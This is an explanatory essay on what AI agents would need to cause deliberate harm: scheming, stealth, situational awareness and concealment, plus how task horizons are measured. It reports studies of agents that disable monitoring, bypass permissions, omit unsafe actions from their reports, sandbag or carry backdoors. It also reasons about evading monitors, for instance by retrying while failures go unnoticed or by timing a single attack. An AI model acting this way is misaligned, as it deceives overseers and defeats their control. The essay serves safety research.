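# What AI agents would need to be able to do to cause deliberate harm, and whether its arrival can be forecast

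## What separates deliberate harm from an accident, and why does ability matter?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps using tools such as a computer, a code repository or a web browser. A user gives it a task, such as finding out why a program crashes. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text. The model uses that result to write the next command, and continues this way until it reports back or runs out of time. Most current models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is the closest thing available to a record of why an agent did what it did.

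Agents can do harm accidentally or deliberately. An accident is harm from an agent that was trying to do what its user asked and failed or misjudged. Deliberate misbehavior is an action that the agent chooses because it serves a goal its developers and users do not want, where the agent also represents that they do not want it. Agents are known to cause accidents. Large-scale deliberate harm is harder, because an agent would probably need to carry out long plans with few mistakes, have some understanding of who is watching, and conceal what it is doing. To work out which abilities agents still need to cause deliberate harm, and whether anyone can forecast when they will have them, we have to keep the two kinds of harm apart, which is harder than the definitions suggest.

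### Telling the two apart

An agent operating a desktop computer correctly infers that its user wants to keep a file, but it clicks Delete instead of Save because it misjudges where the buttons are on the screen. This is a very clear case of an accident, and *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a general mistake.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025) describes a clear example of deliberate misbehavior in a test by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The testers gave a model the role of a traffic planner and told it to put public transport ahead of general traffic flow. They also planted a message in the files it had to read, in which the developers said that they cared more about general traffic, would shut the model off if it did otherwise, and had monitoring in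 place. In some runs Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, disabled the monitoring and then pursued its original goal. The testers had supplied both the goal and the warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would develop such a goal on its own.

Meinke calls this pattern scheming, which means covertly pursuing an unwanted goal while appearing to cooperate. It requires a goal that the model can pursue coherently, an awareness that the developers do not want that goal and would interfere, and the inference that it should therefore work against them. Carlsmith (2023) used the word more narrowly in *Scheming AIs*, for models that perform well in training specifically to gain power later. The wider sense suits agents better because an agent's covert actions may have nothing to do with its training.

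The same outcome can be deliberate harm or an accident, depending on what the AI understood. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes instructions for grading a simulated emergency in which an AI can submit an override code that blocks a person's rescue. The grader marks the act as harmful if the AI submits the code knowing what it does, but not if the AI thinks the code confirms the rescue. The person dies in both cases. The instructions' term for the second is "tragic but not murderous."

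This distinction depends on the word "know," which is awkward to apply to software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, also uses knowledge to separate misalignment from mistakes. Misalignment is harm that the AI causes knowingly and against its developer's intent, while a mistake is harm that the AI did not know would follow. The paper defines knowing very broadly. A harmful output counts as misaligned if the reason for it lies inside the model or its training, even if the model could not put that reason into words and researchers would have to find it in the model's internal activity. It counts as a mistake if the reason lies in surroundings the model had no access to, as when an AI makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

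This test is workable but broad. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a loan-screening model with a statistical bias against minority applicants is misaligned, and so is a chatbot that flatters. Neither misbehaves deliberately in the ordinary sense. Deliberate misbehavior is narrower, because the agent has to represent the goal as unwanted and act to achieve it.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents back to their owners, classifies harm by the operator's intent rather than the agent's. If the operator is benign, the harm is unintentional, even if the agent adopted a harmful intermediate objective. That makes sense if the aim is to find a responsible human. But it would group the traffic planner that disabled its monitoring with the agent that clicked the wrong button, so it doesn't help explain what greater ability adds.

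In practice, researchers mostly judge what a model knew from its chain of thought. Jones and colleagues search the chain of thought for deliberate harmful planning, but they call this method fragile because the text may omit or misstate the model's real reasons. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is a complete account of its reasoning.

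Evidence of planning is not enough to show that harm was deliberate either. In one of Jones and colleagues' cases, a user wanted a single restricted account on a machine, but a slight ambiguity in the request misled the agent into changing the login settings for the entire machine. Jones and colleagues separate this case from general mistakes because the agent made the change step by step and on purpose. But the agent took the change to be part of its task, so the harm was an accident by the definition above.

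### What each kind of harm requires

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. Propensity is how often it tries to do something it is able to do. Opportunity is the access and the gaps in supervision that let an attempt succeed.

Deliberate harm requires an unwanted goal, ability and opportunity at the same time. An agent with an unwanted goal and no restrictions does little damage if it cannot carry out a plan, and a very able agent with wide access does no deliberate damage if it never tries. Even an able agent that does try will fail if it lacks access or a competent monitor stops it.

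Versions of this split are already in official use. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice tells AI developers to examine a model's propensities and "affordances" as well as its capabilities. Anthropic divides its own risk estimate into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Tests of covert ability matter to both parts, because a model that is good at concealment might slip past the monitors and might also have hidden its propensities from the people who tested it. Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview, which its staff use heavily, already had the opportunity to perform most of the actions that worried the company.

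An accident requires much less than deliberate harm does, since access and an error are enough. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a Cornell University study, describes an accident that happened while the team was setting up its experiments. They asked an agent to fetch a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. Trying only to find that file, the agent went to the researcher's public code repositories and read in every text file they held. One contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account behind the agent, and university administrators and campus security later became involved.

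The two kinds of harm also call for different defenses. Shah and colleagues point out that standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well for both machines and people when there is no adversary. An agent deliberately trying to cause harm may search for the one weakness left unprotected, which does not happen in an accident.

The difference also affects forecasting. Accidents show up in ordinary use about as often as they happen, so people can count them and follow the trend. Deliberate harm can stay at zero for years while a single requirement is missing, and a long clean record is then little help in predicting what happens once that requirement is met. It therefore matters which abilities are missing and whether anyone can measure them directly.

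### Growing ability pulls both ways

Greater ability most obviously reduces mistakes. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so they list better AI among the main remedies. They doubt that mistakes alone will often cause severe harm, but they allow two exceptions. One is research that produces a dangerous technology without anyone, including the AI, seeing the danger. The other is military use, where competition may push people to deploy systems despite the risk.

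But they also expect the harm from each mistake to grow as AI systems act more in the world, and people do delegate more to agents that work well. *Digital Watch's AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent. Experienced users tended to let the agent run instead of approving each step, and the longest sessions passed forty minutes. These users also interrupted more often when something looked odd, so supervision had mostly changed form rather than disappeared. Still, if an agent makes a third as many errors per task but its users give it tasks with ten times as much at stake, the expected harm from accidents more than triples.

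Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's best-aligned to date, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained this by comparing a careful, seasoned mountain guide with a careless novice. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts, so the added danger can more than cancel the added caution. Anthropic gave three reasons why the same can happen with a more capable model. It does more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding. It solves problems in ways that an average user finds harder to follow. And because it usually does well, users give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, and check on it less.

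Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that the comparison presents the risk as a matter of trust between an expert and a client who chose to climb, whereas most people will be more like passengers on an aircraft in which AI is the engine. They have a point about consent, but the same mechanism applies to aircraft, because airlines fly a better aircraft farther and with more people on board. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models," and Anthropic (2026) again rated alignment risk as very low for that model's successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

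The guide comparison covers accidents and deliberate harm together, but ability affects the two differently. Greater ability makes accidents less likely in some ways and more likely in others, and the net effect depends on how much people delegate. With deliberate harm, a more able agent is better at acting on an unwanted goal and will probably have more access as well. Only a lower propensity for harm can offset this, which would require developers to get better at training unwanted goals out of their models. Anthropic believes it did so with Mythos Preview, which on its measures was less inclined to misbehave than its predecessor.

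### Breaking a rule to finish the job

A large, messy class of cases falls between the wrong click and the disabled monitor. In these cases, an agent meets an obstacle, recognizes that it isn't allowed to bypass it, and does so anyway to finish its user's task.

Jha and colleagues tested for roughly this behavior. They gave agents simple jobs and simulated everyday errors such as missing files, refused permissions and dead web pages. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did something unsafe of medium or high severity, and agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. Among 406 successful runs without errors, the researchers found only one action of medium severity and none of high severity, so the obstacles do seem to trigger the behavior. In one run, an agent that lacked permission to open a file searched the machine, discovered from a log that it had administrator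 rights, and used them to dump the system's stored settings. The dump contained the secret it was looking for and the researchers' access key for OpenAI's service.

Five of the thirteen types of behavior, including getting around access restrictions on remote sites, became more common in OpenAI's larger and newer models. Jha and colleagues say that the data on models other than GPT-5 are limited, but the trend suggests that greater ability won't eliminate careless harm by itself.

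The study calls these episodes "accidental meltdowns" because a harmless error sets them off and no adversary is involved. Whether "accidental" is accurate depends on what the agent recognized at the time, which the study did not measure. Its graders recorded whether an agent planned, attempted, completed and reported an action, and how severe the action was. Some of the 1,297 runs are surely misjudgments and others knowing breaches, but the proportions are unknown.

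In a clearer case from Anthropic, a safeguard stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising the request, but another safeguard stopped that too. Such episodes made up less than 0.001% of interactions. In a handful of them, Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found patterns associated with concealment, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. They were still fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own.

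Cases like this are best classed as deliberate in their means but not in their ultimate goal. They are not accidents, since the agent recognized the rule and broke it. Anthropic draws a similar line in its risk assessment, which excludes "honest mistakes" but includes harm that is a side effect of a misaligned action, whether or not the model intended the harm. These cases are also not scheming in the full sense, because the agent's motive ends with the task and doesn't require a plan that outlasts the session. But the behavior can look the same. Carlsmith warned in 2023 that a model that cares only about its score on the current task may still fake good behavior to get it.

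An agent can show several of the skills that deliberate harm would require, such as spotting a barrier, finding a way past it and hiding what it did, without having a lasting unwanted goal. This also makes it harder to say when deliberate harm overtakes accidents. Someone who counts every knowing breach as deliberate will put that date earlier, perhaps much earlier, than someone who counts only harm by agents with unwanted goals of their own.

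## Which abilities would an agent need to pursue an unwanted goal competently?

An agent that disguises a blocked request to finish its user's task has to keep up the disguise for only a few minutes, but an agent pursuing a goal of its own might have to do so for weeks, among people who would shut it down if they noticed. Several researchers and organizations have listed what this would take. Their lists overlap, but the authors were asking different questions, and some items are goals rather than abilities.

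### The lists

Carlsmith wrote the earliest of these lists, in 2023, about models in training rather than agents at work. A schemer in Carlsmith's narrow sense needs situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and understands how it is being trained. It needs a goal that reaches beyond the training episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. And it has to perform well in training because it expects this to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. For example, a model that solves a coding exercise so that its developer will deploy it and give it access to more computers is a schemer, but one that solves it because it wants the score is not.

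Only situational awareness is an ability in the ordinary sense. Having a long-range goal and performing well to gain power are matters of motivation, although the second also requires the model to understand that good performance would help it do so. The list is therefore an awkward test of what a model can do. A very able model might fail it only because it has no goal beyond the episode, and if later training gave it one, it could become a schemer without learning any new skills.

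Carlsmith also points out that scheming takes continual extra reasoning. The model has to reason backward from a distant goal to what it should do today, and keep checking for chances to escape, while a model that simply does the task has to do neither. Developers might be able to make this extra reasoning harder, for instance by putting models under time pressure so that they have to reason in text that people can read.

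Meinke's wider definition of scheming doesn't require a training setting or a desire for power. The model can have any goal, as long as it can pursue that goal coherently, knows that its developers would interfere, and concludes that it should work against them. Meinke distinguishes covert subversion, where the model takes an unwanted action while avoiding detection, from deferred subversion, where it appears to comply for the wrong reasons. Deferred subversion includes faking good behavior, which for the time being may require little more than doing the job, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

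In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind list two abilities and leave out goals. They define stealth as the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness as the ability to reason about oneself, one's environment and one's deployment in order to achieve something. They call both prerequisites for *successful* scheming, so a model could scheme badly without them. They also say that a model that fails their tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. That claim is strong because it requires both abilities to be necessary for every severe harm of this kind.

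Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview concentrates on three abilities:

- Opaque reasoning is the ability to complete a task without depending on readable reasoning about it.
- Secret keeping is the ability to avoid mentioning a task while doing it. A model told never to reveal a code word, even in its chain of thought, faces no difficult problem, but it needs control over what it writes.
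- Careful and decisive action is the ability to recognize a good opportunity, act on it, and hold back the rest of the time.

General skill is deliberately left off this list because Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task in its risk scenarios if it had enough computing time, no monitoring, and the freedom to fail and try again. The three abilities are those a model would need to do the same tasks unseen and on the first attempt. By August 2026 Anthropic had also included the ability to disguise actions, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

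In February and March 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied what the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could and could not do as agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. The same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries. To model an adversary, an agent has to predict where a defender will look and how they will respond, which is harder than knowing that a monitor exists.

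All of these authors think the agent must have some understanding of who has power over it, or be able to hide from them, and most include both. They disagree about whether pursuing a goal belongs on the list. Meinke treats coherent pursuit of a goal as part of the ability to scheme, whereas *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) restates Meinke's requirements and defines goal-directedness as a propensity to use one's abilities consistently toward an objective. Only Anthropic and METR single out judgment about when and how to act, perhaps because they were assessing agents that companies already used heavily. None of the lists explicitly includes the ability to carry out a long task without serious mistakes, although Meinke's coherent pursuit comes close.

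*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, objects that the field has not defined what an observation must show to count as scheming. It also argues that ability without propensity is a risk "of a different order," because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That seems right about the size of the risk, but an agent needs much the same skills whether its goal came from training, a prompt or a saboteur, so it makes sense to list the skills separately from propensity.

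### Forming a plan and carrying it out

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, separate abilities from goals by splitting the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that." The first factor depends mainly on what Balesni and colleagues call scheming reasoning. The agent has to realize that someone with opposing goals can interfere with it through oversight, and that it should bide its time, evade or disable the oversight, or change what the other party wants. Goals and propensities belong in the middle factor. The last factor depends on opportunity and on the abilities needed to do the damage, such as inserting vulnerabilities into a developer's systems, faking research results convincingly,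 or persuading a powerful person to do something extreme.

An agent might work out that it should disable a monitor but be unable to find the file that controls it, so forming a plan and carrying it out are separate abilities. To form the plan, the agent has to know that its goal is unwanted and that someone is watching, and to carry it out, it needs technical skill, reliability and good timing. This distinction covers most of the abilities but is not exact, since Balesni and colleagues include in scheming reasoning the ability to execute the strategy "in at least some settings."

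An agent may have to conceal its planning as well as its actions. Balesni and colleagues distinguish visible scheming reasoning, which a monitor can easily read, from reasoning that the model disguises in its output and reasoning that never appears in any output a monitor can see. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An agent that has to write out its plans can't keep them private by default, as a person can.

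Ruan and colleagues tested what moves an agent from one stage to the other. They built 400 scenarios around ordinary tasks that an agent could complete honestly, and varied whether the agent had a long-term goal such as preserving itself, whether it would be replaced if it failed, how much advice it got on pursuing the goal, and which parts of its work were monitored. Giving agents the goal increased scheming the most. Advice helped them turn reasoning about scheming into covert action. Alibaba's Qwen models schemed in nearly every scenario after a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similarly high rates. Agents threatened with replacement often reasoned about scheming but didn't act on it. Some agents acted covertly with no sign of it in their reasoning.

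So an agent can make a plan it doesn't carry out, or act with no visible plan. The agents that needed hints may not have lacked an ability. A hint tells an agent how to do something, but it also suggests that somebody wants it done, and Ruan and colleagues can't fully separate the two effects. They also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during construction, so their rates don't reflect how often agents scheme in ordinary use. The models o1 and o4-mini are also far behind the best models of late 2026.

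The agent also doesn't have to form the plan itself. Balesni and colleagues note that a malicious person or another AI could fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to execute a plan it could never have devised. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents" that write vulnerable code only under certain conditions. Such a model can do the same damage without understanding that anyone objects, in which case the harm isn't deliberate on its part.

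### How the requirements depend on the harm

In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that would require the model to act very reliably over a long period and evade detection, but less reassuring about one-off acts. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it could not reliably hide what it had done on complex tasks.

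These weaknesses matter much more for a long operation, because Anthropic expected that a handful of clearly detected attempts could lead it to withdraw the model, modify it or monitor it far more closely. An agent with a long plan could therefore never make a noticeable mistake, write a revealing sentence in its reasoning or misjudge how closely people were monitoring it. By contrast, an agent that wanted to leak documents it could already open would only have to get them onto the internet once.

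Anthropic rated nine routes to harm by how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). Leaks scored low on both and were the route Anthropic was least able to rule out. It also considered them the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

The table compares four kinds of harm that Anthropic describes: leaks, sandbagging, hidden copies on Anthropic's own computers, and escape to outside computers. Most entries are inferences from those descriptions, not Anthropic's own ratings.

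| Kind of harm | Long, reliable execution | Knowledge of its situation | Concealment | Choosing the moment | A goal that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single destructive act, such as leaking documents | Not needed | Little beyond what it has access to | Only until the act is done, if the damage is permanent | Helpful | Not needed |
| Subtle underperformance on safety research | Not needed, since each act is simple | Must recognize safety work and know how good its work normally looks | Errors must pass as honest ones | Any single task matters little, but the overall rate matters a lot | Needed across very many sessions |
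| A months-long concealed operation inside the developer | Essential | Detailed and up to date | Constant, in reasoning, actions and system records | Needed repeatedly | Needed, though written instructions can carry it |
| Operating outside the developer's control | Essential, both to get out and to keep going | Detailed knowledge of security, then of the outside world | Intense during the escape, then mainly toward suppliers | Critical during the escape | Needed, though written instructions can carry it |

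Unlike the other abilities, subtle underperformance takes little skill. An agent can write buggy code or pursue an unpromising idea without elaborate planning, and may therefore leave nothing suspicious in its chain of thought. To do serious damage, it would have to do this very often, but not so often that its safety work looked much worse than its other work. Anthropic doubted that Opus 4 would do this, for reasons other than a lack of ability. The strongest was that it had found no dangerous goal that was stable across sessions. It also relied on people reviewing the model's work, and estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to implement a given experiment or safeguard.

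The two long operations need the same abilities in different proportions. A hidden copy running on the developer's own machines would occupy expensive chips, and many employees might notice that they were busy. An escaped copy would face fewer of the developer's monitors, but it would first have to move its weights (the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model) past limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. It would then have to buy or steal computing power without alarming the suppliers. Anthropic thought sustaining such an operation was near or beyond the limit of Opus 4's abilities.

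Some brief acts are difficult, though. Anthropic considered an agent that sabotages safety research through a few well-chosen actions, and rated such sabotage low in frequency but high in complexity. The company's researchers try not to rely on any single result, so the agent would have to find an experiment that mattered and tamper with it effectively where nobody was likely to check. Brief acts can also do serious harm. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a short sequence of actions that smuggles out the weights of a model capable of developing biological weapons. Weak reassurance about one-off acts is therefore a bigger gap than the example of leaked documents suggests.

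### Substitutes for missing abilities

An agent can sometimes make up for a missing ability. For example, an unreliable agent can keep trying until it succeeds if its failures go unnoticed. Suppose an agent succeeds at some harmful act once in every ten attempts, and keeps trying until it succeeds or someone catches it. If supervisors notice half of its failures, it will succeed before they catch it about 18% of the time. If they notice only one failure in a hundred, the same agent will succeed about 92% of the time.

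Balesni and colleagues expect that agents usually won't get to iterate like this, because their failed attempts will probably be caught. But they note that some safeguards respond to suspicious behavior by temporarily swapping in a weaker, trusted model, without asking a person to investigate. An agent could then make many attempts without alerting anyone.

Running many copies in parallel helps with some harms and not others. It suits subtle underperformance, where each copy can do the same simple thing without consulting the rest. It is much less useful when the copies have to coordinate. Anthropic worked through a case in which a model has n good opportunities, decides independently at each one whether to attack, and wants to attack exactly once. Its best policy is to attack with probability 1/n each time, which gives a probability of exactly one attack of

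(1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

The chance of exactly one attack is 4/9, or about 44%, with three opportunities, and it falls toward 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of opportunities n grows. So even a perfectly tuned model would usually attack never or more than once, and every extra attack gives monitors another chance to catch it.

Copies that can communicate don't have this problem. Anthropic argued that its agents communicate through text, such as code changes and internal messages, which automated systems or employees monitor. It concluded that someone would probably notice a complicated plan that spread to hundreds of copies over a few days. This is plausible for a closely watched company, but it depends on people looking. Thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, which the company discovered only in a later review.

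An agent without a lasting goal of its own can still pursue one set by written instructions. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Opus 4 showed little initiative to escape. But when testers simulated a copy already running on an outside server with altered standing instructions, it was very likely to keep working independently toward whatever goal those instructions set. A copy that misbehaved once could therefore pass its goal on in writing to copies that would never have adopted it themselves. A memory file can work in a similar way. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to start inserting flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the company's own alignment audit did not detect this behavior.

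People can also supply abilities that an agent lacks. An agent that can't plan around a company's defenses might persuade an employee to help, or follow a plan that someone else provides. Anthropic said its monitoring would work less well if a competent human adversary had poisoned the model's training data, because the data could include detailed instructions on which actions to take and how to coordinate them. It thought such an attack was very unlikely.

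The need for concealment depends on the setting more than the need for any other ability does. An agent doesn't need to hide if nobody reads its logs, and it needs to hide only briefly if the damage is permanent and people review its work afterward. Anthropic accepts that after-the-fact monitoring is unsuitable for actions that can't be undone. This dependence on the setting weakens the claim by Phuong and colleagues that severe harm is almost impossible for an agent that fails their tests. The claim may hold under competent supervision, but an agent that is poor at stealth could still do severe harm where supervision is worse.

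Situational awareness is harder to do without, because an agent that doesn't know its developers object to a goal can't, by definition, be misbehaving deliberately. But that knowledge is basic, and the agent doesn't need to deduce everything else on its own. In Meinke's traffic-planning test, the agent learned about the monitoring from a message in its files.

There is therefore no single level of ability at which agents in general become able to cause deliberate harm, because the threshold depends on the harm and the setting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut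 it down. The setting also matters. Balesni and colleagues observe that a model with superhuman powers of persuasion can't use them if its only job is to sort inputs into categories and it has no space to write out its reasoning. A developer can also lower the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one wider access or checking less of what it does.

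## How long a task can agents finish, and what does that measure?

To run a concealed operation for months, an agent would have to complete long tasks. The best-known measure of that ability is the task horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of the results soon became central to arguments about how fast AI is advancing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical critique, credits the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development.

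### How METR computes the horizon

METR's tasks are mostly jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization turns an agent's results into one number:

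1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. METR runs the agent on each task six times and records each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.
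3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success on a task of any length.
4. The horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the version of the task set that METR used from January 2026. People typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those.

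The curve in step 3 is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is human time and p is the probability of success on tasks of that length. METR fits α and β to each agent's results. The log odds of success fall by β each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

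In a made-up example, an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths. With t in minutes, the best fit has an α of about 6.9 and a β of about 1.

| Human time | Successes in 100 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 73 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 27 | 27% |
| 16 hours | 5 | 5% |

The 50% horizon is then 2^6.9 minutes, or about two hours, although none of the tasks was two hours long. The same agent's 80% horizon is only about 45 minutes. To carry out a long concealed plan, an agent would need a success rate well above 80%, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure horizons at such rates accurately.

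A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent might run all night on a one-hour task and fail. The forty-minute sessions that Anthropic recorded with its coding agent were measured in elapsed time, so they can't be compared with horizons.

An agent with a 50% success rate tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. When METR gave GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. Every run had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs, whereas the standard method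 would predict about 60%. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could carry out a particular plan. An agent with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some eight-hour jobs and consistently fail at some that take a person twenty minutes.

### How fast it has grown

METR's original paper found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most later estimates give a shorter doubling time, especially for recent models. An early one, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its own figures in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and again in November 2026 with much longer tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the doubling times.

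| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely changed in January 2026 from the earlier seven months (about 213 days). Progress appears faster when the calculation leaves out the older models. This is evidence of faster progress, but a shorter period contains fewer models, and METR also changed its tasks between estimates. The difference between doubling times of 131 days and 3.6 months (about 110 days) is therefore too small to show that progress sped up again during 2026.

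METR had to keep changing the tasks because they became too easy for agents. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) explained in its progress report for February. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best agents would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this prediction was much too conservative.

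METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is about 600 times GPT-4's horizon and close to the level that Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance of being exceeded by the end of 2026.

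### Weaker where feedback is slow or unclear

These figures come mostly from tasks that a program can check. Developers train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a success. This method suits code that can be tested automatically. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree.

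Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found signs of this in its data. Progress had accelerated on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on another test, for which developers had done less of this kind of training. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. It still warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check.

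METR's November update tested such work. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation takes technical skill, but the designer also has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the test could mislead people. No program can check these judgments for a model while it works.

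In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used similar material in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which included a set of rated conceptual arguments among its five tests (METR, 2026). A model's score on such material depends on how well it matches human ratings, so some of the shortfall could reflect differences of opinion rather than bad reasoning. The failure at designing evaluations is stronger evidence, because in that task METR's staff were judging work they might have used.

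The models are improving at judgment tasks too. A year earlier, METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar," while newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar." Evidently, the newer designs still weren't good enough for METR to want the results. It's hard to say how fast the gap is closing, because there are few such tasks and people have to grade them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

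Companies see a similar gap in ordinary work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on jobs its employees gave them than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on its index of general capability.

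The investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) made the largest estimate of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. According to Faisal's summary, agents' horizon on real work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons projected from METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

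These ratios probably overstate how far METR's own measurements are from real work. Naam compared the companies' data with horizons projected from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, so the ratios include any error in that projection. But METR agrees that its measurements differ from real work. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole result rather than only what a program can test.

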